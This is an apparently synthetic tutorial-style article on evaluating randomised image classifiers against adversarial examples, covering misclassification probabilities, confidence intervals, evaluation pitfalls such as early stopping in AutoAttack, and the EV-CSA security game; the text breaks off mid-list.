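# Adversarial robustness of randomised classifiers: estimating their error and bounding an adversary's advantage

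## What a randomised classifier is and how an attack on it differs

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry" for a photograph. Most classifiers are deterministic, meaning they give the same photograph the same label on every run. A randomised classifier makes random choices as it runs, often by altering the photograph slightly before labelling it, so it can label the same photograph "cat" on one run and "dog" on the next.

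Engineers build randomness into classifiers mainly to defend them against adversaries. An adversary can make a neural network err by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice, and a change that works once against a deterministic classifier works every time. Randomness removes that certainty, though it may leave the classifier just as easy to fool on average. In *Mix'n'Squeeze*, Sharad, Marson and colleagues (2018) presented a noise-based defence as secure even against an adversary who knew everything about it except its future noise. By 2020 they had reported attacks that beat it. Evaluating such a defence requires a way to measure attacks that succeed only some of the time.

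### Labels, adversarial samples and distortion

Write f(x) for the true label of an input x and C(x) for the label that a classifier C returns. Let x be a photograph of a cat, 224 pixels high and 224 wide. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so x is a list of 150,528 numbers. Suppose the classifier gets it right, C(x) = cat. The adversary looks for a second image x' that meets three conditions:

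- x' is close to x: the distance d(x, x') is at most ε;
- x' still shows a cat: f(x') = cat;
- the classifier gets it wrong: C(x') ≠ cat.

The image x' is an adversarial sample and ε is the distortion limit. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular label, such as "lorry".

How much change ε allows depends on how one measures distance. The L0 distance counts the pixels that changed. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 4/255 lets the adversary change all 150,528 values, each by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100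 pixels by 25 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8. A change of the same L2 size, spread evenly over the whole cat photograph, alters each value by 255/√150,528 steps, or about two-thirds of a step.

### The misclassification probability

A randomised classifier takes an input x and a second input r, which stands for all the random choices of one run, and returns the label C(x; r). Cryptographers use the same notation for randomised algorithms, as Keeler and Smyth do in *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a tutorial on electronic voting. We call one run with one value of r a draw. For a fixed r, C(·; r) is an ordinary deterministic classifier.

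Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, define the same object without mentioning r. For them a randomised classifier maps each input to a probability distribution over labels, and to get an answer one samples a label from that distribution. A deterministic classifier is the special case that puts all the probability on one label. Either way, the quantity of interest is the misclassification probability

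p(x) = Pr[C(x; r) ≠ f(x)],

with the probability taken over r. It replaces the usual score of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For a deterministic classifier p(x) can only be 0 or 1; for a randomised one it can be anything in between.

Suppose we run the classifier 100 times on an altered cat photograph x' and it outputs "lorry" 70 times and "cat" 30 times, so p(x') is roughly 0.7. The first two conditions for x' to be an adversarial sample have definite answers, but the third holds on 70 draws and fails on 30. Each value of r has its own set of inputs that fool the classifier, and the adversary does not know which r the next run will use. Sharad and colleagues conclude that it is no longer meaningful to speak of a set of adversarial samples. The term "adversarial sample" is still usable only if it refers to an x' within the distortion limit that the adversary intends the classifier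 to misclassify.

Randomising a classifier changes what an adversary can do, even when the average error stays the same. Suppose two classifiers each face 100 adversarial samples. A deterministic one always misclassifies the same 70, while a randomised one misclassifies each of the 100 with probability p(x') = 0.7. Both have an average error of 70%. An adversary with a copy of the deterministic classifier can test the samples offline, discard the 30 that fail and submit only samples that are certain to succeed. Offline testing doesn't help against the randomised classifier, because all the samples are equally good and the next submission still fails with probability 0.3. Sharad and colleagues built their defence around this unpredictability.

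The adversary can respond by looking for a better sample. In the formulation of Pinot and colleagues, it searches the whole region within the distortion limit for the x' with the largest p(x'), so that the change fools as many draws as possible and not just one. If that region contains a sample with p(x') near 1, the randomness gives very little protection.

### Fresh randomness and kept secrets

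In this literature, "randomness" can mean either fresh randomness, which is drawn anew for every query, or a secret, usually called a key, that the defender draws once and keeps.

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes that each classifier keep its own secret key and use it to transform its inputs. For example, the recognition system in each self-driving car would have a different key. In *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), the key is an order for shuffling the pixels within each small block of the image. The same key applies to all training and test images, and the server has to store it safely. A block of n pixels allows n! keys, so a block of 16 pixels allows about 2 × 10¹³.

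A classifier with a kept key is deterministic once the defender draws the key. The only remaining uncertainty is that the adversary doesn't know the key, and one query can remove much of that uncertainty. Suppose x' works against 70% of possible keys, and the adversary submits it twice to the same classifier. The second result always matches the first, so x' succeeds both times with probability 0.7 and fails both times with probability 0.3. If the classifier instead uses fresh randomness for each query and p(x') = 0.7, the two results are independent, so the probability is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for two successes, 0.09 for two failures, and 0.42 for one of each.

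Before that first result arrives, the two cases look much alike to the adversary, which can treat an unknown key as noise. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) tests one such attack, which builds adversarial samples using 30 guessed keys.

### Common designs

The simplest randomised classifier adds a random value to every pixel and passes the result to an ordinary network. Some versions do this many times and return the most common label. Region-based classification, a 2017 defence by Cao and Gong, labels 10,000 random images from a small cube around the input and returns the majority label. Voting removes most of the randomness. If 70% of the noisy copies are labelled "lorry", a vote over 10,000 of them will practically always return "lorry".

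One way to build a randomised classifier is to train several classifiers and pick one at random for each query. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) gives the general form as a family of functions, each with a probability. The probability of a label is the total probability of the functions that return it. With three equally likely networks, an image that fools two of them has p(x') = 2/3. To raise p(x') to 1, the adversary needs a single image that fools all three.

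**Randomised smoothing** turns a classifier into a smoothed one, which returns the label the original is most likely to give when Gaussian noise is added to the input x. Cohen and colleagues proved that this label cannot change within a certain L2 distance of x, and that the distance grows with the probability that the original gives that label under noise. The smoothed classifier is deterministic, but nobody can compute its label exactly for a neural network. A working program instead estimates the label from a finite number of noisy copies of x, which makes the program randomised. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a variant that denoises each copy with a diffusion model before labelling it.

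**Diffusion purification** cleans an input with a diffusion model, a generative network that produces images by removing noise in many small steps. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the input up to some intermediate level, has the model remove it, and gives the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, some versions also add fresh noise during the removal steps, while others add noise only beforehand. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that the internal noise affected the purified image about 170 times as much as attack-sized changes to the input did. Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *NADD*, reported a record 44.23% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at an L∞ limit of 4/255.

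### Randomized Squeezing, step by step

The defence that Sharad and colleagues first called Mix'n'Squeeze, and renamed Randomized Squeezing in the 2020 version of their paper, belongs to the pixel-noise family. It builds on feature squeezing, an earlier defence by Xu and colleagues that reduces the detail in an image so that many small changes to it end up having the same effect. Feature squeezing alone is deterministic, so an adversary with a copy can find the changes that survive it. Randomized Squeezing puts a layer of noise in front. For each image it receives, the classifier does the following:

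1. It draws a new random key.
2. From the key, a pseudo-random generator produces a separate value between −δ and +δ for every pixel and colour channel. That makes 784 values for a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit and 150,528 for the cat photograph.
3. It adds each value to its pixel and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. A pixel at 0.95 that receives +0.08 would reach 1.03 and becomes 1. (Wrapping round instead would turn this nearly white pixel nearly black.)
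4. It squeezes the image, either by cutting the number of brightness levels or by smoothing each pixel with its neighbours.
5. It runs an ordinary trained network once and returns the label.

Each key is used for only one image, so the randomness is fresh, even though the word "key" may suggest a fixed secret. The network runs only once, so there is no vote to average out the noise. The defence doesn't change training, so it can be placed in front of an existing network.

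Noise can make the effect of changing a pixel uncertain. Suppose the squeezing step rounds values below 0.5 to 0 (black) and values above 0.5 to 1 (white), and let δ = 0.2. An adversary raises a pixel from 0.45 to 0.55. Without noise, this always flips the squeezed pixel from black to white. With noise, the original pixel turns white if the random value added to it exceeds 0.05, which happens with probability 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. The altered pixel turns white if the random value exceeds −0.05, which happens with probability 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. The adversary therefore raises the probability of white by 0.25, instead of from 0 to 1. A pixel at 0.1 always stays black, because the noise can raise it to at most 0.3.

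The same arithmetic applies to unattacked images, so the noise size δ is a compromise. On handwritten digits, with black-and-white squeezing and δ = 0.2, Sharad and colleagues measured almost no loss of accuracy (99.33% to 99.31%), presumably because most pixels in those images are already close to 0 or 1. The loss was larger for colour photographs. With squeezing to 4 bits per channel (16 levels), accuracy on CIFAR-10's small photographs fell from 93.11% to 81.27% at δ = 0.05. On ImageNet it fell from 68% to 61% at δ = 0.1, though this was measured on only 200 images.

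### Security games and the adversary's knowledge

Claims such as "secure against a fully informed adversary" come from cryptography, where they have a precise form. A security game is a probability experiment between a challenger, who runs the system honestly, and an adversary, who wins by doing something that a secure system should prevent. In the standard example from Keeler and Smyth, the adversary chooses two messages, the challenger encrypts one of them at random, and the adversary guesses which. Many games also give the adversary an oracle, an interface that answers certain queries without revealing how. Albrecht's lecture slides *Definitions!* describe it as a button that the adversary can push. The adversary's advantage is how much more often it wins than it would by guessing at random. If it identifies the message correctly 60% of the time, its advantage is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. An adversary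 who submits altered images is not choosing between two messages, so there is no 0.5 to subtract, and its advantage can be the probability that enough of the images fool the classifier.

A game must also specify what the adversary knows. A white-box adversary knows the whole classifier and the defence. Against Randomized Squeezing, that means the network's weights, the squeezing method, the value of δ and the generator. A grey-box adversary knows only part of this; in the experiments of Sharad and colleagues, it knows the network but not the defence. A black-box adversary has only public information, but if it can send inputs and see the labels, it can train a substitute network on them, and samples that fool the substitute often fool the original.

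Even a white-box adversary, who can estimate p(x') for any candidate by running its own copy of the classifier as often as it likes, cannot tell how the next run on the defender's machine will turn out. Liu and colleagues also study a stronger adversary who knows the random values the classifier draws, which they note is realistic if the seed of the random number generator leaks. For that adversary the classifier is deterministic again, and every p(x') is 0 or 1. Sharad and colleagues insist on an unpredictable key for the generator because all the uncertainty that the noise creates depends on it.

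## Estimating the error from per-sample misclassification probabilities

To estimate p(x), an evaluator runs a copy of the classifier on x many times and computes the fraction of wrong labels. Averaging these fractions over many inputs gives an estimated error rate. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to judge how far to trust the result and to avoid scoring mistakes, some of which have moved published figures by ten points or more.

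### From repeated runs to an error rate

Start with n inputs x₁, …, xₙ whose true labels are known. They can be natural images, which give the error in ordinary use, or the adversarial samples that an attack produced, which give the error under that attack. The evaluator then does the following:

1. Run the classifier m times on each input, with fresh randomness every time.
2. For each input xᵢ, count the wrong labels kᵢ and compute the estimate p̂(xᵢ) = kᵢ/m.
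3. Average the n estimates: Ê = (p̂(x₁) + … + p̂(xₙ))/n.

If the altered cat photograph is mislabelled in 140 of 200 runs, its estimated misclassification probability is 0.7. If two other images are mislabelled in 20 and 0 of 200 runs, the estimated error is the average over the three images, (0.7 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 27%.

To see why this average is the right quantity, suppose the classifier labels each input just once. Let Wᵢ be 1 if it gets xᵢ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The expected value of Wᵢ is 1 × p(xᵢ) + 0 × (1 − p(xᵢ)) = p(xᵢ). Expected values add, so the expected number of errors is p(x₁) + … + p(xₙ), and dividing by n gives the expected share of errors:

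expected error = (1/n) Σ p(xᵢ).

For a deterministic classifier, the formula reduces to the ordinary error rate. The formula also holds if the classifier reuses one noise pattern for a whole batch of images, because expected values add even when the outcomes depend on each other. But the confidence calculations below require independent draws.

For each attack, Sharad and colleagues ran Randomized Squeezing 200 times on each of 100 adversarial samples, producing 20,000 labels. Their formula for the error adds up the 100 estimated probabilities without dividing by 100, so it gives the expected number of errors. A sum of 30 means an error rate of 30% only because there are 100 samples; with 60 samples, it would mean 50%. Their definition for deterministic classifiers does divide by the number of inputs, so this looks like a mistake in notation.

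The 20,000 labels form a grid with a row for each sample and a column for each run. Averaging a column gives the error in one run, and averaging a row gives p̂ for one sample. The overall average is the same either way, but an evaluator who keeps only the column averages cannot tell which samples failed or how often.

### How far to trust one estimate

If x has misclassification probability p, the number of wrong labels K in m independent draws follows a binomial distribution:

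Pr[K = k] = C(m, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of m. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses this distribution directly. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the value at which k or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call it exact because it needs no normal approximation, and it contains the true p at least 95% of the time. For 140 errors in 200 draws it runs from about 63% to 76%.

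The familiar approximation p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/m) is nearly as good in the middle of the range, but it breaks down at the ends. With no errors in 200 draws it gives 0 ± 0, as if the evaluator had proved that the classifier never fails. For the exact limit, ask how large p could be if 200 draws in a row came out right. The probability of that is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015.

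After 200 draws without an error, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 1.5%. This limit is one-sided because only an upper limit is of interest; the two-sided interval reaches 1.8%. By the same calculation, 200 errors in 200 draws show, with the same confidence, that p is at least about 98.5%. After m draws without an error, the upper limit is approximately 3/m, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free draws.

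These limits hold for one sample at a time, so among 100 samples, up to five of the 95% limits will be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all 100 at once, an evaluator can allow each a 0.05% chance of being wrong, which raises the limit for a sample with no errors from 1.5% to 3.7%.

Some evaluators apply a pass/fail rule instead of estimating the error. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested a defence that resizes each image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random. They counted an attack on a sample as successful only if the classifier got the sample wrong 10 times out of 10, and under this rule they reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. For a single sample, ten errors in ten draws show only that p is at least 0.74 with 95% confidence, and a sample with p = 0.9 meets this rule just 35% of the time. The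 evidence is much stronger when every sample in a test set meets it. If 100 samples are all misclassified ten times out of ten, their average p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence.

### How far to trust the average

Usually the evaluator wants to know about more inputs than the n in the test. Suppose the n inputs are an independent random sample from a large population, such as all the photographs the classifier might meet. Chance now enters twice, in which inputs came up and in which labels the draws produced. For a single random input, the variance of the estimate splits into two parts:

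Var(p̂(x)) = Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/m.

The first part measures how much the true probabilities differ from input to input. The second is the binomial variance of an estimate from m draws, p(1 − p)/m, averaged over the inputs. Taking the mean over n independent inputs divides both parts by n:

Var(Ê) = Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nm).

More draws per input shrink only the second part of the variance. With n = 100 and m = 200, that part is at most 0.25/20,000, because p(1 − p) is never larger than 0.25. This corresponds to a standard deviation of at most 0.35 percentage points. The first part can be far larger. If p is 1 for 30% of inputs and 0 for the rest, Var(p) = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the standard deviation is √(0.21/100), or 4.6 points. Even a million draws per input would not make this estimate more reliable, because all the uncertainty comes from the choice of inputs.

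The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated error for 100 inputs in three populations, each with an expected error of 30%.

| Misclassification probabilities | 1 draw per input | 200 draws per input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for 30% of inputs, 0 for the rest | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 0.1 for half, 0.5 for half | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.3 for every input | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |

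The middle column is constant because Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] always equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the expected error. The standard deviation is therefore at most √(μ(1 − μ)/n) for any number of draws, and one can calculate this bound from just a published accuracy and the number of test images. Sharad and colleagues measured 61% accuracy on 200 ImageNet photographs, so the standard deviation could be as high as 3.4 percentage points. For their 81.27% accuracy on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the bound is 0.4 points.

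If only the average is needed, the best use of 20,000 runs is one draw on each of 20,000 inputs, which would reduce the standard deviation to 0.3 points in all three populations. Generating that many adversarial samples usually takes too much computation. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics cards to run one strong attack on 1,024 ImageNet-sized photographs. Rerunning the classifier on an existing sample takes little computation by comparison, and repeated runs are the only way to learn p(x) for each sample.

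The choice of inputs matters less in two situations. If the evaluator makes a claim only about the 100 images tested, the first part of the variance disappears. If the evaluator compares two classifiers on the same images, an image that is hard for both raises both errors and has little effect on the difference. Suppose adding noise turns correct answers into permanent errors on 14 of 200 images and changes nothing else. The difference is 7 percentage points with a standard deviation of 1.8, about half the uncertainty of either accuracy on its own.

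### What one average can hide

Suppose one classifier always misclassifies ten of 100 adversarial samples and never the other ninety, while a second misclassifies each of the 100 with probability 0.1. Both have an expected error of 10%. The first makes the same ten errors in every run, so an adversary has ten samples that are certain to succeed. The second makes about four to sixteen errors per run, and no sample is certain to succeed against it.

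Two draws per sample are enough to tell these cases apart. The first classifier gets 10% of the samples wrong on both draws, while the second gets only 1% wrong on both. The share of these double errors estimates the average of p². Subtracting the square of the expected error from that average gives Var(p), which is 0.09 for the first classifier and 0 for the second. With m draws per sample, the average of kᵢ(kᵢ − 1)/(m(m − 1)) also estimates the average of p², using all pairs of draws.

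A plot of the individual estimates shows more than any single number. Sharad and colleagues drew one for handwritten digits, using the version of their defence that smooths each pixel with its neighbours. Each attack has a strip of 100 cells, and the shade of each cell shows p̂. Without noise, every cell is fully dark or fully light. At δ = 0.5, many cells have intermediate shades, so some samples that always fooled the classifier without noise now fool it only some of the time.

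Such plots can mislead when there are few draws, because chance spreads the estimates out even if every sample has the same p. With p = 0.1 everywhere and m = 10, about 35% of the samples show no errors and are easy to mistake for a robust group. With m = 200, most of the estimates fall between 6% and 14%.

### Majority voting

Returning the most common label over several runs can change the misclassification probability drastically. Suppose there are two classes and 101 votes. The vote is wrong if at least 51 draws are wrong, which has probability

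Σ C(101, j) pʲ (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ʲ, summed over j from 51 to 101.

Majority voting lowers the error on inputs that most draws classify correctly and raises it on inputs that most draws misclassify. If every input has a misclassification probability of p = 0.4, voting reduces the error from 40% to about 2%. If every input has p = 0.6, voting increases it from 60% to about 98%. The effect is weaker near one half, and at p = 0.45 the error falls only to 16%.

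With more than two classes, p alone doesn't determine the outcome of a vote. Suppose the classifier labels an image of a cat "cat" with probability 0.4, "dog" with 0.3 and "lorry" with 0.3. Then p = 0.6, but "cat" is still the most likely label, and a vote over many samples will usually return it. To predict the effect of voting, the evaluator has to record how often each label came up, not only how many were wrong.

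The same pattern appears in real defences. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested diffusion purification on 510 CIFAR-10 images. They scored the defence once with a single purification per image and once with the network's outputs averaged over 50 purifications, which has much the same effect as a vote.

| Images | Accuracy, 1 purification | Accuracy, average of 50 |
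|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (test for the L∞ attack) | 88.82% | 93.33% |
| Attacked, L2 limit 0.5 | 70.00% | 77.65% |
| Attacked, L∞ limit 8/255 | 43.53% | 41.76% |

Averaging raised accuracy on the unaltered images and under the weaker attack, where most draws were right, but lowered it slightly under the stronger attack, where most draws were wrong. Whether averaging makes a defence look better therefore depends on how strong the attack is.

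Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that relying on a single purification is an invalid way to run this kind of defence, and they use a majority vote over several purified copies instead. The vote strengthened the defence, but their new attack still defeated it. They object to the design, and the single-draw error is still meaningful. If the deployed system purifies each image once, an adversary faces p(x'), and the evaluator should report the average of p. If the system takes a vote, the evaluator should treat the whole vote as one draw of a new randomised classifier and estimate its misclassification probability in the same way. This distinction also matters for randomised smoothing, whose guarantees apply to the most likely label and not directly to the output of a single noisy run.

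An evaluator with 50 draws per image can estimate both errors from the same runs. The share of wrong labels among all draws estimates the single-draw error, and the share of images on which the combined answer is wrong estimates the error of the vote. A report should state which error it gives.

### Stopping at the first failure

So far the adversarial samples have been fixed. In practice, an attack program produces them by improving a candidate in many small steps and occasionally checking whether the classifier misclassifies it. Stopping at the first misclassification makes sense against a deterministic classifier, which will repeat the error on that sample, but a randomised classifier may have made the error by chance and may classify the same sample correctly next time.

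Take a poor candidate with p = 0.05. If the program checks it 100 times, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A program that stops at the first failure will almost certainly stop here, with a sample that the classifier still labels correctly 95% of the time. The evaluator can then go wrong in either direction:

- Counting the lucky failure as a success makes the attack look far too strong, since the sample scores as if p were 1.
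- Running the sample again gives an honest estimate of 5%, but for a sample the attack gave up on too early. A few more steps might have raised p to 0.7, so the defence looks too strong.

AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks for benchmarking image classifiers, had this fault. Liu and colleagues noticed that its version for randomised defences left diffusion purifiers with higher accuracy than a simpler attack did. They traced the problem to how it selects samples: it accepted a sample after a single evaluation gave a wrong label. Their repair evaluates each candidate 20 times and keeps the one that the classifier labels correctly least often.

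On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit, the repair lowered the measured accuracy of DiffPure, a diffusion purifier published in 2022, from 62.11% to 56.25%. With the simpler attack, it was 55.96%. The repair also lowered the measured accuracy of two other purifiers, from 57.81% to 46.88% and from 50.20% to 40.62%. Under an L2 limit, the drops ranged from 0.6 to 6.5 points. On one of the purifiers, the repaired program took nearly 25 hours, about five times as long as the simpler attack, so Liu and colleagues used the simpler attack for the rest of their experiments.

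*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) had already reported that AutoAttack has a similar weakness against defences that apply random transformations to an image. AutoAttack did much worse than attacks designed for randomness, and its random version did worse than its standard one. The paper gives early stopping as one reason. Since two groups found the problem with different families of defences, high accuracy under unmodified AutoAttack is weak evidence that a randomised classifier is robust.

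### Scoring chosen samples on new draws

Evaluating each candidate 20 times is much better than evaluating it once, but selecting the one with the most errors biases its estimated misclassification probability, p, upward. Suppose an attack produces ten candidates for an image, each with a true p of 0.5, and the evaluator runs each one 20 times. By chance, the highest of the ten error counts will be about 13.4 on average, so the selected candidate will appear to have p = 0.67. With 200 evaluations per candidate, the apparent value is still about 0.55.

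Using separate draws for choosing and scoring avoids this bias. The evaluator uses the first batch to decide which sample to keep, then discards those results and runs the chosen sample m more times with fresh randomness. These new draws had no influence on the choice, so their average is an unbiased estimate of p for the chosen sample, however it was chosen. In the example, the estimate would be near 0.5. The evaluator should also make sure that the program doesn't reset its random number generator to the same seed before scoring, since that would repeat the old draws.

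Running the attack is also a form of selection, because the program adjusts the image in response to the random draws. If it uses only a few noise patterns, it may fit the image to those patterns and produce a sample that works less well on others. Liu and colleagues describe how their repaired program selects a sample but don't say whether they scored it again afterwards. In the 2018 analysis of Randomized Squeezing, the adversary picks the samples with the highest estimates and those estimates are taken as exact, so the adversary's calculated advantage has the same upward bias.

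Du and colleagues' framework, MEFA, separates the attack from the scoring. The attack stage alters each image and saves either the version from the last step or the one with the highest classifier loss (a measure of how wrong the output is), rather than the first version that happened to fail. The scoring stage purifies each saved image a chosen number of times with new noise, averages the network's outputs and takes the top label. The evaluator can therefore change the number of purifications without repeating the attack. For one slow purifier, scoring took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation.

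Du and colleagues rescored an earlier attack, DiffAttack, and their results show how much the scoring rule can matter. The original DiffAttack paper reported that the attack reduced a diffusion purifier's accuracy to 46.88%. Under Du and colleagues' scoring, accuracy was 55.49% with one purification per image and 61.57% with 50. Different test images could explain part of the gap, but with 510 images the standard deviation from sampling them is at most about 2.2 points. Du and colleagues warn that scoring an attack at the first failure overstates its success. Under their scoring with 50 purifications, their own attack reduced accuracy to 42.75%.

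They also measured how much the result varies between repetitions, using three trials on the same 60 images. With one purification per image, accuracy under attack was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%, a standard deviation of 5.36 points. The standard deviation fell to 2.55 points with 30 purifications and to 1.67 with 50, where each trial differed from the next by a single image. Three trials are too few to measure the standard deviation precisely, but the variance formula does predict that it falls. The 1.67 points also reflect only the variation between trials on those 60 images. If each trial used a new random set of 60, with accuracy near 57%, the standard deviation could be as high as 6.4 points, and extra purifications would do little to reduce it.

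## Writing the attack as a security game

An estimate of p(x') describes one altered image. An attack also depends on how many images the adversary may submit, whether it may pick the photographs that are easiest to alter, and whether it can practise on the classifier first. A security game fixes these rules in advance, so two evaluators who test the same defence measure the same thing. Sharad and colleagues call their game "evasion under chosen-sample attacks", or EV-CSA. Evasion means fooling a classifier after training, when the adversary can no longer influence it. The chosen samples are the images the adversary submits for scoring.

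### The game line by line

The 2020 version, written for targeted attacks, runs as follows:

1. The challenger sets two counters to zero: q for submissions and n for successes. It also opens an empty list of submissions.
2. It gives the adversary four inputs: the distortion limit ε, the number N of samples to submit, a description of the classifier, and a set of natural images to start from, such as a public test set. N can't exceed the size of this set.
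3. The adversary runs, with access to two oracles called Classify and Attack.
4. When the adversary has used its N submissions, or stops, the challenger outputs the success rate n/N.

The Classify oracle takes any image, runs the classifier on it once and returns the label. The Attack oracle takes a starting image x, an altered image x' and a target label, and does the scoring:

1. If q has reached N, it ends the game.
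2. If the adversary has already used x as a starting image, it rejects the submission.
3. It adds 1 to q and puts the pair (x, x') on the list.
4. It runs the classifier once on x'. If the label is the target and d(x, x') is at most ε, it adds 1 to n.
5. It returns nothing to the adversary.

The counter q goes up before the distance check, so a sample whose distance exceeds ε still uses up an attempt. Stopping early doesn't help the adversary either, because the challenger always divides by N.

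The published listing of the game lacks two checks that an implementation needs. It doesn't check that the target differs from the true label, so an adversary could submit an unaltered cat image with the target "cat" and score almost every time. It also doesn't check that x belongs to the set of natural images, so a cat image with one changed pixel could pass as a new starting image. Sharad and colleagues clearly intend both conditions, since their text requires a wrong target and describes samples made from the given set.

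### Why scoring goes through an oracle

The Attack oracle is a device for scoring the game, and no real adversary has one. The game would not need it for a deterministic classifier, because the adversary could submit N images and the share misclassified would be the same every time it was counted. A randomised classifier may get the same image right on one run and wrong on another, so the oracle runs it exactly once per submission and scores the result. The fraction of successful submissions, n/N, is therefore a random variable, and the adversary's advantage is the probability that it reaches the threshold τ.

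Classify makes its own random draw, so the label it returns for x' may differ from the one the Attack oracle gets. A white-box adversary gains nothing from Classify, since it can run its own copy of the classifier. Sharad and colleagues include Classify for weaker adversaries, such as one that trains a substitute network on the labels it collects.

An evaluator who has recorded repeated runs doesn't need to program the game. In a grid of 100 samples by 200 runs, with one sample per starting image, each column records one play with N = 100, and the share of errors in that column is the success rate.

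### A game with three submissions

Let N = 3 and let the set contain photographs of a cat, a dog, a ship, a horse and a frog. The attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts, and the L∞ limit is 4/255. A white-box adversary alters each photograph as well as it can and estimates the misclassification probabilities on its own copy of the classifier. It gets 0.9 for the cat, 0.7 for the dog, 0.6 for the ship, 0.3 for the horse and 0.1 for the frog. It submits the altered photographs of the cat, dog and ship because they have the highest estimates.

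| Submission | Largest change | Label drawn | q | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered cat | 4/255 | dog | 1 | 1 |
| Altered dog | 4/255 | dog | 2 | 1 |
| Altered dog again | 4/255 | none (rejected) | 2 | 1 |
| Altered ship | 3/255 | lorry | 3 | 2 |

The game outputs 2/3. The dog was a better sample than the ship, but it failed on the single draw the rules allow. In another play with the same images, all three would succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378. Over many plays, the success rate averages (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6)/3, or about 73%.

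Much of that 73% comes from the adversary's freedom to leave out the horse and the frog. If the challenger had picked the three photographs at random, the average would have been 52%, the mean of all five probabilities. Other games remove this choice. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) defines one in which the challenger gives the attacker a single image x and oracle access to the classifier, and the attacker must return an altered version of x. In EV-CSA, the effect of this choice depends on N. If an attack always works on 30 of 100 photographs and never on the rest, its success rate against the same classifier is 100% at N = 25 and 30% at N = 100.

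The right rule depends on the application. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complain that most papers on defences assume rules that match no actual security problem. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can't choose a different match, but can crop the picture or film it off a television screen because viewers will put up with it, so a small ε would be the wrong limit for this adversary. But a spammer who only needs to get some message through can choose the starting point freely.

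### What changed between 2018 and 2020

The first version of EV-CSA was simpler.

| Rule | 2018 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary submits | x' | x, x' and a target label |
| Limit on changes | none | d(x, x') ≤ ε |
| Repetition | never the same x' twice | one attempt per starting image |
| A submission scores if | C(x') ≠ f(x') | C(x') is the target label |
| The adversary receives | the label | nothing |

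In the 2018 game, an adversary could cover the cat photograph in grey fog until the classifier failed, as long as the image still showed a cat. The distortion limit rules this out. The 2018 rule also requires the true label f(x') of every altered image. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that this kind of rule is usually impossible to measure, since nobody has labelled the altered images. With a small distortion limit ε, an evaluator can assume that x' still shows what x showed and use x's label.

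The ban on repeating x' was meant to stop an adversary from reusing one good sample, but it only rules out exact copies. Suppose an adversary finds one altered cat photograph with p(x') = 0.95. By changing a different pixel by 1/255 each time, it can make 25 distinct images that should all have nearly the same misclassification probability. It would score about 95% at N = 25 with a single photograph, even though the classifier might resist attacks on every other photograph in the set. The 2020 rule requires 25 different photographs, so the success rate measures how widely the attack works. However, the game then leaves out an adversary who keeps resubmitting one image until it is misclassified, the kind considered in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023).

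The 2018 game returned the label, so the adversary could choose each submission based on the previous results, which Sharad and colleagues stressed as a strength of the game. Withholding the label prevents this, but how much protection that gives depends on the other rules. If the classifier uses fresh randomness for each submission, a white-box adversary loses nothing, because the result of one draw gives no information about the next. An adversary without a copy of the classifier loses N labels, but this hardly matters if it can query Classify without limit.

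### The fault in the untargeted rule

For untargeted attacks, the 2020 version has the adversary submit only x and x', and replaces the test for the target label with C(x') ≠ C(x). The submission scores if the classifier labels the altered image differently from the starting image. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this the prediction-change rule and distinguish it from two others:

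- prediction change: C(x') ≠ C(x);
- corrupted instance: C(x') ≠ f(x);
- error region: C(x') ≠ f(x').

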